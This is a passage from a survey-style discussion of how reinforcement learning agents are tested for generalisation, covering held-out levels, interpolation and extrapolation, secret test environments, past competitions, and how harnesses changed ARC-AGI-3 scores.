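- *Everything except some held-out levels.* The agent may train on any level apart from a few reserved for the test. MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, and the NetHack Learning Environment, based on a notoriously difficult dungeon game, commonly work this way.

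Kirk and colleagues argue that the third design should be the standard for all reinforcement learning research, including work that isn't about generalisation. They concede that it tests generalisation "only in a very weak sense", since it rules out little besides memorisation. But it matches a wider range of real situations than the older practice of testing on the training levels, which they would treat as a special case.

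This is a sensible default. It takes almost no extra work for anyone who already has a generator, and it removes one explanation for a high score. It also suits researchers who want to measure learning as it happens, as Machado and colleagues do with Atari, because the training curve already measures performance on new levels if nearly every episode takes place in one. However, such a design shows very little about an algorithm's tendency to memorise, because the agent rarely sees the same level twice. In CoinRun, two networks trained on unlimited levels had gaps of only 0.8 and −0.2 points between training and test performance, although they differed by 10 points on new levels when both trained on 500.

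Cobbe and colleagues prefer a small pool of training levels for comparing algorithms. They accept that performance with unlimited levels is a reasonable proxy for generalisation, but warn that well-chosen settings can speed up learning there without making the policy generalise any better from limited experience. Using a small pool to measure generalisation from limited variety is compatible with reserving a separate set of levels for testing, which helps ensure that reported scores reflect performance on levels the agent hasn't trained on. Neither method helps with an environment such as an ordinary Atari game, which has no generator to produce new levels.

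In all three designs, a level's seed is an arbitrary number that doesn't indicate how the level differs from others, such as whether it has more enemies or longer jumps. Kirk and colleagues consider this a serious limitation. If a policy fails on new levels, the experimenter can't tell which kind of variation caused the failure without labelling the levels by hand or examining how the generator works. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) proposes a partial remedy for games with several cooperating agents. The program that checks whether a generated level is solvable also labels the kind of cooperation the level requires, so the training and test pools can have matching mixtures of these kinds.

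### Recent use of the split

Held-out levels are now routine in work with Procgen. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, examined the published code of twelve projects and found that eleven test on levels outside the training pool. Training setups vary more. The original hard setting was 500 levels and 200 million steps. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the 500 levels but uses eight games and 50 million steps, while Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025), in *Impoola*, give the hard setting as 1,000 levels and 100 million steps. The generalisation gap depends on both the number of levels and the number of steps, so hard-setting scores from different papers may not be comparable. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) reports final returns on the same 200 fixed Procgen levels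 used for training. This is a legitimate way to study learning, but a reader who knows Procgen as a generalisation benchmark could easily mistake the scores for held-out ones.

Researchers have also applied the split outside its original setting. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) used a million recorded steps per game from 200 Procgen levels for training and levels from 201 upwards for testing. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) used the single-training-level design that was missing from the 2021 survey. Each MiniGrid agent trained on one level for two million steps and was then tested on 1,000 unfamiliar ones. That MiniGrid task has few possible layouts, so the experimenters added random noise to the observations to ensure that no test observation had occurred in training. A poor score could therefore be partly due to the noise.

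Trumpp and colleagues' results show why it helps to plot both the training and held-out curves. They replaced the step in IMPALA that passes on every position in the processed image with one that averages over positions. In the easy setting, the two networks scored similarly on training levels, but the new one did clearly better on held-out levels. Over all 16 games, their largest version had 35% fewer parameters than IMPALA and scored 17% higher on held-out levels. Training scores alone would have hidden most of that difference.

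Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for memorisation inside the network. PPO trains an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which predicts future reward, and the two often share an internal representation *Z* of what the agent observes. Garcin and colleagues measured the mutual information I(Z; L), which is high if someone could tell from *Z* which training level the agent is in. In Procgen, giving the actor and critic separate representations lowered it by 20% for the actor and raised it by 35% for the critic. They connect the actor's value to the generalisation gap with the bound

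gap ≤ √(2D² · I(Z; L) / N),

where *N* is the number of training levels and no expected return is larger than D/2 in size. The idea is that an actor which can't tell levels apart can't memorise them individually.

The bound can't hold for every policy if *L* means only the current level, because I(Z; L) is then at most ln *N*. For 100 levels and returns between 0 and 1, *D* is 2 and the right-hand side is at most 0.61, but a lookup table for 100 of the coloured corridors described earlier has a gap of 0.94. The information term would have to include everything the policy has learned about the whole pool, as it does in similar bounds for supervised learning. The measured quantity can still indicate that a network can recognise its training levels, but it doesn't bound the gap.

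In the largest recent experiment on pool size, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026, *Stack more levels*) trained PPO agents on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 generated Super Mario Bros. levels and tested them on 1,000 others. One agent received rewards only for progress and finishing, while the other two also received them for killing enemies or for collecting coins and power-ups. The table gives the percentage of test levels won.

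| Training levels | Runner | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 22.2 | 20.2 |
| 1,000 | 46.2 | 54.0 | 53.5 |
| 10,000 | 63.0 | 82.3 | 75.1 |
| 50,000 | 64.8 | 68.0 | 85.5 |

Adding training levels helped up to 10,000. Beyond that, the runner plateaued, the collector kept improving and the killer got worse. Every agent trained for the same total number of steps, so those with 50,000 levels visited each one less often, and Arimura and colleagues suggest that the killer needed more practice per level than the others. That would be the opposite problem to memorisation, which comes from too much repetition.

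These numbers are hard to compare directly with CoinRun's. A level counts as won if any of ten attempts succeeds, so if the attempts are independent, the runner's 64.8% could correspond to a success rate on single attempts anywhere from about 10% to 65%. All the test levels have more than ten coins and more than ten enemies. Arimura and colleagues describe this filter only for the test set, so the training levels may have been easier on average. They also give no scores on the training levels, so readers can't tell whether the runner that won 9.1% of new levels after training on 100 had memorised those 100 or had never learned to finish them.

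## Holding out chosen features of the environment

A test on new level seeds can show that a policy fails to generalise, but not which changes between levels cause the failure. Kirk and colleagues therefore argue that benchmarks built purely on level seeds slow down research on generalisation. Such benchmarks measure a broad mixture of abilities, so a researcher can't isolate one specific weakness to work on.

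Alternatively, the experimenter can choose what differs between training and test. In the coloured corridors described earlier, for example, an experimenter could keep a training corridor's sequence of turns and repaint its walls in a new colour. A policy that looks up its turns by wall colour would fail, and since nothing else has changed, the new colour must be the cause. A *shifted test* uses levels that differ from the training levels in a way the experimenter has chosen.

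With a random split, a large gap between training and test scores has to come from training. In a shifted test, the gap may instead arise because faster traffic or a heavier robot is harder for any policy to handle. To tell these causes apart, the experimenter needs a separate measure of how hard the test levels are, and a good one is difficult to find.

### What can vary

Kirk and colleagues sort environments by which part of the problem changes from level to level. Their example of a self-driving car covers all four possibilities:

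- the *starting state*, such as the city the car drives in;
- the *appearance*, meaning what the agent observes, such as the weather and the light;
- the *dynamics*, such as how slippery the road is;
- the *reward or goal*, such as where the passenger wants to go.

In their 2021 survey of 52 environments, Kirk and colleagues found that 39 vary the starting state, 27 the appearance, 19 the dynamics and 19 the reward. Only one varies the dynamics alone, and none varies the reward alone. They attribute this to engineering effort, because rearranging or repainting objects is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics. If the goal varies, the designer also has to tell the policy which goal applies, because otherwise no single policy could succeed on every level.

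Features also differ in the kind of values they take. Friction is continuous and the number of enemies is a count, but both are ordered, so a test value can lie between the training values or outside their range. Colour schemes and game modes have no order, so this distinction doesn't apply to them.

### Inside and outside the training range

With controllable features, the experimenter can train on one value, a few or the full range of each feature separately, and the test values can then lie inside or outside the training range. This gives three kinds of test:

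- *Interpolation*: the test settings lie within the region that training covered.
- *Combinatorial interpolation*: each feature takes a value that occurred in training, but the combination is new.
- *Extrapolation*: at least one feature takes a value outside its training range.

Kirk and colleagues illustrate this with a simulator that has adjustable friction and gravity. In each training level, either friction or gravity is set to 1, and the other is set between 0.5 and 1. On a graph of friction against gravity, the training levels form two sides of a square.

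| Friction | Gravity | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Interpolation |
| 1 | 1 | Interpolation |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Combinatorial interpolation |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | Combinatorial interpolation |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Extrapolation (friction) |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | Extrapolation (both) |

The survey's general definition doesn't quite fit this example. It places combinatorial interpolation inside the *convex hull* of the training settings, the smallest region without dents that contains them. Here the hull is a triangle containing only points where friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5. The two combinatorial examples lie outside it, with sums of 1.0 and 1.4. The example works if the region is instead the square of all pairs in which both values are between 0.5 and 1, which is also the more natural reading of "new combinations of familiar values".

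Training on those two sides never combines low friction with low gravity, so the policy cannot learn that they can vary independently. Training on a wider band of settings would make all these tests easier.

Kirk and colleagues rank the tests by how hard they expect them to be, from easiest to hardest:

1. interpolation along an ordered feature, such as a friction value between two familiar ones;
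2. new combinations that involve an unordered feature, such as a familiar colour scheme with a familiar number of enemies that never occurred together;
3. extrapolation along an ordered feature, such as more enemies than ever before;
4. extrapolation along an unordered feature, such as an entirely new type of enemy.

A test is also harder when more features leave their training range at once, or when the agent trained on fewer or less varied levels. Training longer on the same levels helps only up to a point. Kirk and colleagues reached this ranking by reasoning about the tests and didn't run experiments to confirm it.

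### What happened with physical parameters

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a large experiment on interpolation and extrapolation. They used six simulated control tasks. Four were classic exercises, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, and two were robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, that had to learn to walk. Each task had two or three adjustable physical parameters and came in three versions:

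- D (deterministic) keeps every parameter at its default value.
- R (random) draws each parameter from a range around the default at the start of every episode.
- E (extreme) draws each parameter from the two intervals on either side of that range.

In the Pendulum task, for example, the length and mass are both 1 in D and between 0.75 and 1.25 in R. In E, each is either between 0.5 and 0.75 or between 1.25 and 1.5. Since every parameter in E is outside its R range, a failure in E can't be traced to a single parameter. No version includes a pendulum with a length of 1.4 and a mass of 1.

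Packer and colleagues trained on each version and tested on each, which gives nine pairings. Writing RE for training on R and testing on E, they defined three scores:

Default = DD

Interpolation = RR

Extrapolation = (DR × DE × RE)^(1/3)

Each is a success rate, such as the percentage of episodes in which a robot walks 20 metres. They preferred success rates to the return because a heavier robot uses more energy and so collects less reward for the same walk. The extrapolation score is a geometric mean, so a policy with success rates of 90%, 90% and 0% scores zero.

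They compared two plain algorithms, A2C and PPO, with versions designed to generalise. EPOpt runs a batch of episodes in different settings and, after a warm-up, learns only from the worst 10% of them. RL² gives the policy a memory that lasts for two episodes in the same setting, so it can infer the physics as it acts. The table shows the average success rate over the six tasks, in per cent. The RL² agents used a recurrent network, and the others in the table used a simple feed-forward one.

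| Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL² with PPO | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

Packer and colleagues conclude that plain algorithms generalise better overall than specialised ones, and that training on varied physics often works well for interpolation. The second conclusion is well supported, but the first needs some care. Three of the four specialised combinations already did badly in the default test, where the environment is the same in training and testing, so they mostly failed to learn rather than to generalise. RL² with A2C kept 73% of its default score under extrapolation, compared with 62% for plain PPO. EPOpt with PPO beat plain PPO on all three scores, although it was better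 only on the three tasks with continuous actions.

The size of the drop from one column to the next is less informative than it seems, because Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on D would struggle in R and fail in E. They also trained and tested on E, which would indicate how hard the extreme settings are for a policy trained on them, but none of their three scores uses this pairing.

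### Borrowing variations that someone else made

An experimenter who picks the ranges can make a test as easy or as hard as they like. One way to avoid this is to use variations that other people created for another purpose. Many Atari games, for example, have extra modes and difficulty settings that their designers added to entertain players. The Arcade Learning Environment supports 414 such variants across 48 games.

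In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DQN on the default variants of four games for 50 million frames. They tested the policies in nine other variants without further training. To find out how hard each variant was, they also trained new agents in it from scratch for the same number of frames. The table shows six of the nine, with scores averaged over five training runs.

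| Variant | What changes | Trained in default | Trained in variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, mode 4 | Some cars speed up and slow down | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Freeway, mode 1 | Buses, more traffic, higher speeds | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Hero, mode 1 | The game starts at level 5 | 82 | 1,425 |
| Breakout, mode 12 | Bricks are invisible until hit | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders, mode 1 | The shields move | 259 | 754 |
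| Space Invaders, mode 9 | Aliens are invisible until hit | 179 | 518 |

In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road as often as it can. Going up and avoiding the cars works in every variant, but DQN evidently learned something narrower. In mode 1 it scored 0.2, while a policy that always repeats the best action scores 5.0. Similarly, in Hero, agents that started at level 1 got as far as level 3 or 4, but when they started at level 5 they scored 82, about the same as repeating one action (76). Level 5 introduces few new game mechanics, so Farebrother and colleagues suspect that the agents had memorised routes through the earlier mazes.

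Borrowed variations often change several features at once. Mode 1 of Freeway, for example, changes the vehicles' appearance, number and speed, so we can't tell from the low score which of these caused the failure.

In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) had the same problem with human-designed levels. They wrote level generators for four simple video games, each with an adjustable difficulty between 0 and 1, and trained A2C agents on a new level in every episode. They tested the agents on newly generated levels and on the five human-designed levels that came with each game.

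The agents had almost no chance to memorise individual levels, but some still failed on the human-designed ones. In Frogs, a version of Frogger, agents that trained on gradually harder levels won 57% of new generated levels at the highest difficulty and none of the human-designed levels. Justesen and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the generator's distribution of levels rather than to individual levels. In Solarfox, agents did about as well on human-designed levels as on generated ones.

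Justesen and colleagues compared the layouts statistically to find out why the agents lost the human-designed Frogs levels. One of these levels has a river in the starting row, which the generator never produces. But the other four closely resemble some of the generated levels, and the researchers couldn't explain why the agents lost those too. In Boulderdash, all five human-designed levels are very unlike the generated ones, but agents trained at full difficulty averaged between 5.1 and 10.3 points on them, compared with 8.3 on generated levels of the same difficulty. Similarity of layout therefore didn't reliably predict which levels an agent could handle.

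Robotics researchers sometimes hold out an entire scene. In CALVIN, a simulated robot arm at a desk follows written instructions in four scenes, called A, B, C and D. Researchers usually train a policy in the first three and test it in D. According to *Language-Conditioned Imitation Learning with Base Skill Priors under Unstructured Data* (2023), the scenes differ in the texture of the desk and in the positions of the door, drawer, light, switch and button. *VLM4VLA* (2026) describes the scenes as differing mainly in colour, and holds out D so that large models can't succeed merely by fitting the colour schemes they have seen. A policy could fail in D because of the change in appearance or the change in layout.

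Holding out a whole scene doesn't guarantee a hard test. In *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a policy trained by imitating demonstrations, without reinforcement learning, completed the first instruction in D 96.0% of the time, but completed five in a row only 50.6% of the time. We would need comparable scores from the familiar scenes to tell how much of the drop comes from the new scene and how much from the long chain of tasks. *CounterAlign* (2026) also found that plain imitation already works well in D, and suggests that CALVIN's training data is varied enough to prepare a policy for the new scene.

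### Overfitting, or a test that is too hard

Extrapolation may be impossible without prior knowledge, in which case failing to extrapolate need not show overfitting. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a policy that starts with no knowledge and trains on a single level of NetHack. On other levels it may encounter new monsters, and nothing in its training determines how to deal with them. Kirk and colleagues think standard methods are unlikely to extrapolate at all. The repainted corridor is different because the training levels contained everything the policy needed to ignore the walls.

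They answer that extrapolation is possible but requires more than standard methods. A designer can supply the missing knowledge by training on related environments, building assumptions into the network, or using a policy that adapts during the episode. Failure on ice is also a problem for a robot that will have to walk on it, whether or not the failure is called overfitting.

An experiment can sometimes distinguish between the two explanations. Farebrother and colleagues saved their Freeway agents every 500,000 frames and tested each saved policy in the other variants. In both versions of mode 1, the test score rose at first and then fell as the agent continued to train in the default game. The agent had learned something useful and then lost it, which is good evidence of overfitting. If the variant had simply required knowledge that the agent couldn't get, the score would have stayed low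 throughout.

Dropout and L2 regularisation largely removed this decline, raising the final score from 0.2 to 5.8 in mode 1 and from 15.8 to 20.6 in mode 4. However, the 5.8 in mode 1 is barely above the 5.0 obtained by repeating one action, so the regularised policy may have kept little more than a general tendency to move up. Regularisation also lowered the score in Breakout from 43.4 to 31.0.

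The same study shows how easily one can misjudge a test's difficulty. Farebrother and colleagues treated the score of an agent trained in the variant as a theoretical upper bound for DQN. In mode 1 of Freeway that score was 4.8. But regularised agents from the default game reached 25.4 after another 50 million frames of training in mode 1. Agents that spent all 100 million frames in mode 1 reached only 7.5.

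In *TAPE*, Pan (2026) tried to remove such complications by holding out only the dynamics of a very simple environment. The state is a row of 32 cells, each 0 or 1. At each step the agent flips one cell, and then a hidden rule updates the whole row. The rule is an *elementary cellular automaton*, in which a cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. The rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of the eight patterns that three cells can form, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The agent has 32 steps to turn every cell to 0. The rule stays fixed within an episode, and 30 rules occur only in the test.

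Pan trained seven kinds of agent, with 20 training runs each. They succeeded in 6.2% to 8.2% of episodes under the training rules and 3.6% to 5.6% under the held-out rules. Every agent lost between 2.4 and 2.9 percentage points, or 30% to 42% of its original success rate. Success rates clearly fell, but it is much less clear how much of the drop is overfitting.

The first complication is that 22 of the 30 held-out rules are chaotic, meaning that they produce irregular patterns that are hard to control. Pan's method of splitting the rules selects ones that behave as differently as possible from each other, without regard to difficulty. As a reference, Pan used a planner that knows the true rule and tries 512 random sequences of eight actions at every step. It succeeded only 18.7% of the time, and in a separate check with one episode per held-out rule, it solved none of the chaotic ones.

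Pan also tested a program that keeps a list of candidate rules and lowers the probability of those that don't fit its observations. It succeeded in 27.3% of episodes under the training rules and 20.2% under the held-out ones. Pan ran it with only the training rules as candidates and also with all 256 rules. The second version starts with every rule equally likely, so it cannot overfit to the training rules, and any drop in its success rate must come from the held-out rules being harder.

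Some of the agents also couldn't do the task in the environment they had trained in. When Pan trained two variants of DQN on one rule at a time, both succeeded almost every time under two of six rules and never under the other four. One of those four was Rule 204, which leaves every cell unchanged. The agent then only has to flip each 1 to a 0, which takes at most 32 steps. An agent that can't do this has failed to learn the task, and a held-out test would reveal little more about it.

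Pan acknowledges that low success isn't necessarily evidence that an agent failed to infer the rule, and that the planner is only a reference point. On a shorter row of 16 cells, an agent trained on a single chaotic rule succeeded 95% of the time under that rule, compared with 10% for the planner. Training and test sets with the same mixture of stable, periodic and chaotic rules would give a better estimate of how much the agents overfit.

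### Combining generated layouts with controllable features

Researchers can test what a policy depends on by varying controllable features, but these features alone rarely provide enough variety to prevent memorisation. Adjusting the number of enemies in a maze is easy, but designing 10,000 mazes by hand is impractical. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend that new environments combine a generator for the layouts with settings that let the researcher control the features of interest.

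Some environments already combine procedural generation with features the researcher controls. Obstacle Tower generates the layout of its floors and lets the researcher control their visual appearance. MiniHack, which is based on NetHack, lets the researcher describe a level in as much detail as they want and generates the rest.

Such an environment allows two tests of the same policy. Suppose an agent trains on thousands of generated mazes with up to five monsters each. The experimenter first tests it on new mazes with up to five monsters, then on new mazes with eight. If it fails the first test, it hasn't learned to handle new layouts. If it passes the first but fails the second, the extra monsters are the cause. The experimenter can train another agent on mazes with eight monsters and compare the two to see whether eight are too many for any agent.

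## Keeping the test environments secret

Holding out levels or features hides them from the agent but usually not from its designer. Anyone can download Procgen, train an agent, test it on held-out levels, change the learning rate and test again. After fifty rounds, the agent still hasn't trained on any test levels, but the researcher has chosen its settings by their effect on the test score. This process leads to the environment overfitting that Whiteson and colleagues warned of. Advocates of secret tests argue that this will eventually happen to any public test, even if nobody intends it.

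A fixed set of public environments is the easiest to exploit. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games for AI systems, has 25 public games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's makers released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying the moves of human players. Like Brute on Atari, the program is an open-loop memoriser, which means it repeats stored actions without using what it observes.

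Hiding the test tasks isn't enough to prevent overfitting if the public tasks closely resemble them. The Foundation describes how a developer could overfit to its two earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which consist of static puzzles. The developer asks a model to invent similar puzzles and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats this until it has covered millions of puzzles. The Foundation believes that something like this has happened, intentionally or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's numbering of colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta) although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC data, but training on the public puzzles alone could explain it.

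### Open, secret and meta-generalised designs

Whiteson and colleagues proposed three kinds of test that are harder for designers to tune to. All three start from a *generalised environment*, G = ⟨Θ, µ⟩, where Θ is a set of environments and µ gives the probability of drawing each one. In the helicopter task, each environment in Θ has a different wind.

In the *open* design, the evaluator publishes G. Designers can draw any number of environments from it and tune their agents in them without limit. The evaluator then tests the submitted agents, drawing a new environment for each trial. Designers don't know which winds will come up, so they can't tune an agent to a particular one, but they can still tune it to the published distribution. This leads to uncertainty overfitting if that distribution is only a guess at real winds.

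In the *secret* design, the evaluator hides G, gives designers only a fixed set of sample environments, and tests agents on other environments from the same G. Designers therefore have to build an agent that would work under any distribution that could plausibly have produced the samples. The evaluator doesn't need a formula for G, and can collect environments and keep some back. But designers can no longer run the test themselves, so a neutral third party has to run it and keep the secret for as long as anyone wants to compare results. Whiteson and colleagues thought this was feasible for competitions but probably not for comparing algorithms over the years.

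The *meta-generalised* design replaces the single generator with a public distribution over generators, H = ⟨Γ, τ⟩. In each *meta-trial*, the evaluator draws one generator from the set Γ with probabilities τ and keeps it fixed while the agent faces a series of environments from it. For example, a helicopter might fly several times at one site, in different winds typical of that site, before moving to another. Mixing the winds from all sites into one distribution would not be equivalent, because an agent that stays at one site can learn what its winds are like.

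| Design | What designers get | What it blocks | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | The generator | Data and environment overfitting | Designers can tune to the generator |
| Secret | A few sample environments | These and uncertainty overfitting | A trusted third party must run the test and keep the secret |
| Meta-generalised | A distribution over generators | These and uncertainty overfitting | Possibly far too many trials |

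The meta-generalised design does not rely on secrecy, but it still depends on the evaluator's judgement. Designers can tune to H, so the evaluator has to choose a range of generators that covers the real conditions.

Whiteson and colleagues ran a small experiment to show what a test on many environments can detect. They compared three versions of a learning method that divides each observed variable into cells. One version adjusted its cells to the values it encountered, one used a fixed range wide enough for every environment, and one knew the correct range in advance. For each of three classic control tasks, they tried 3,024 settings of each version on 25 randomised variants and tested the best on 100 others. In all three tasks, the adaptive version beat the fixed one and roughly matched the one that knew the range. In a single environment, a designer could look up the range, so adapting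 would bring no advantage. The experiment supports testing on many environments, but it didn't compare the open and secret designs.

### What competitions hid

Three early Reinforcement Learning Competitions used generalised environments, including a version of the helicopter task called *Generalized Helicopter Hovering*. The agent wasn't told what the wind conditions were and had to adapt to them in flight. Whiteson and colleagues don't report how the entrants ranked, so their case for secrecy is based on reasoning about what designers could do.

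The 2018 Sonic competition provides some evidence. It grew out of a benchmark in *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018). The benchmark has 58 levels from three *Sonic the Hedgehog* games and holds out 11 of the levels for testing. Most objects and textures in the test levels also appear in training, but the layouts are new. An agent may learn on each test level for a million steps, about 18 hours of play. Its score is the average over every episode in that time, and the maximum is close to 10,000. This scoring rewards fast learning, though researchers disagree about whether a test of generalisation should allow any learning.

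| Player | Training levels used? | Mean test score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | No | 1,489 |
| JERK | No | 1,904 |
| Rainbow | No | 2,749 |
| Rainbow | Yes | 2,969 |
| PPO | Yes | 3,128 |
| Humans | Two hours of practice | 7,438 |

Pretraining on the other levels doubled PPO's score but raised Rainbow's by only about 8%. JERK is a script that ignores the screen, runs right while jumping at random, backs up when it gets stuck, and increasingly replays whatever has worked best. It beat PPO trained from scratch, on held-out levels and with a form of sticky actions switched on. A test that allows a million steps of learning therefore doesn't rule out open-loop memorisation, because the agent can memorise the test level during the test. Nichol and colleagues themselves warn that mastering a Sonic level involves some memorisation.

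The paper lists the benchmark's held-out test levels, so they weren't secret. OpenAI made new ones for the contest, according to its *Retro Contest* announcement. Over two months, 229 teams submitted agents, and the organisers ran 4,448 evaluations, about 20 per team. The public leaderboard used five rough levels that entrants couldn't download. But each submission gave its team a score and a video of the agent playing, so teams could still tune to those levels. OpenAI therefore tested the top ten teams on 11 new levels by skilled designers, three times each.

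According to OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) results, the ranking changed between the leaderboard and the final, "but not to a large extent". Dharmaraja, the team that led the leaderboard, also won the final with 4,692 points, while OpenAI's PPO agent, pre-trained on the training levels, scored 4,070. Weak agents had evidently not climbed far by overfitting to the leaderboard, even with twenty rounds of feedback. However, the second-placed team had trained from scratch on each test level, so doing well in the contest didn't require generalising from the training levels.

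The organisers of the 2020 Procgen competition hid whole games, as Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues (2021) describe in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*. Entrants could practise on Procgen's 16 public games but never saw four new ones, called Caterpillar, Gemjourney, Hovercraft and Safezone. They submitted code instead of trained agents. AIcrowd, which hosted the competition, then trained a new agent on each game for eight million steps and tested it on 1,000 random levels. The final had two tracks, one with unlimited training levels and one with only 200 per game.

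Under this arrangement, entrants couldn't tune their algorithms to the hidden games, which limits environment overfitting, and agents trained on 200 levels couldn't do well on 1,000 random ones by memorising their training levels. The same team won both tracks, scoring 0.77 out of 1 with unlimited levels and 0.61 with 200. Other ranks changed a good deal. João Schapke fell from second with unlimited levels to eighth with 200, while the team MSRL rose from seventh to second. These changes show the effect of limiting the training levels. Both rankings average over all 20 games, so they don't show whether anyone did worse on the hidden games than on the public ones.

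Another way to keep a test secret is to withhold the code. Unity ran a contest on Obstacle Tower, its generated tower of floors mentioned earlier. Unity's *Announcing Obstacle Tower Challenge Winners and Open Source Release* explains that it published the source code only after the contest, to stop entrants from reverse-engineering the task or its evaluation. The contest still tested generalisation within the generator's distribution, and the later release let other researchers study and modify the environment.

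### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is the most ambitious recent attempt to keep test environments secret. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and gets no instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. To score efficiency on each completed level, the organisers divide the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the AI system used, and square the result. A system that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1% for that level.

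The organisers held a preview contest in 2025 with three public games and three private ones. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), they ran the final test themselves and capped it at eight hours, which allowed at most 96,000 steps per game. The winner, StochasticGoose, used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen, and scored 12.58% on the private games.

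The full benchmark has three sets of games:

- 25 public games, which show people what the benchmark is like;
- 55 *semi-private* games, which the organisers use to test commercial models over the internet, with a small risk that the games leak;
- 55 *fully private* games, which they use for the prize competition and share with very few partners.

The public games are deliberately easier than the hidden ones and share few mechanics with them. This goes further than Whiteson and colleagues' secret design, in which the samples and the test come from the same distribution. It makes training on imitations of the public games less useful, but it also means that the hidden games come from a different distribution, so a system may score lower on them without having overfitted to the public ones.

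To show that hidden games matter, the Foundation asked researchers to build a *harness* around three public games and then tested it on the rest of the public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. A harness is the software that connects a model to a game, and it may also supply tools or a memory. With a harness from Duke University, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game and 0% on another. Without the harness it scored 0% on both. The Foundation concludes that performance on familiar games doesn't transfer to unfamiliar ones. But the researchers hadn't worked on either of these games, so the harness did transfer to one of them. The example is better evidence that transfer was uneven, and that testing a system on only a few games can give a very inaccurate picture of its ability.

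### The same hidden games, two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on them, depending on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
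|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. At the same reasoning effort, changing the harness changed the score by 36 to 81 percentage points. Astra scored higher in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

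OpenAI had already complained about the official harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation grew too long, so the model had to work out the game afresh at each move. Changing both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra on hidden games later showed an effect in the same direction.

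The right harness depends on what the test is for. ARC Prize thinks a future general AI should manage with the minimal interface, and it wants to compare companies' models on equal terms. OpenAI wants a test that matches how people use its products. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) treats the interface as part of the environment, so changing an agent's observations or available actions creates a different environment even if the task stays the same. On that view, comparisons are fair only when the interface is fixed. But many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did this too. On the same harness, the increase was from 7.8% to 62.7%. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score and labels them.

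Keeping the games secret stopped anyone from tuning directly to them, but it couldn't establish what information a model should be allowed to retain. The organisers of a secret test have to set and publish such rules separately.

### Objections and replies

A secret test can be expensive because it needs environments that nobody has seen and someone to run every submission. To build a benchmark of 135 games, the ARC Prize Foundation tried 414 candidates on 486 people, paying them at least $115 per session. Astra's best run in the Standard harness then cost about $26,000. Organisers can limit the expense. ARC-AGI-3, for instance, ends a level after five times the number of actions a human usually takes. Such limits can affect the results. The Procgen competition allowed two hours of training on one graphics processor, and Mohanty and colleagues report that networks with a recurrent memory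 were too slow to be useful.

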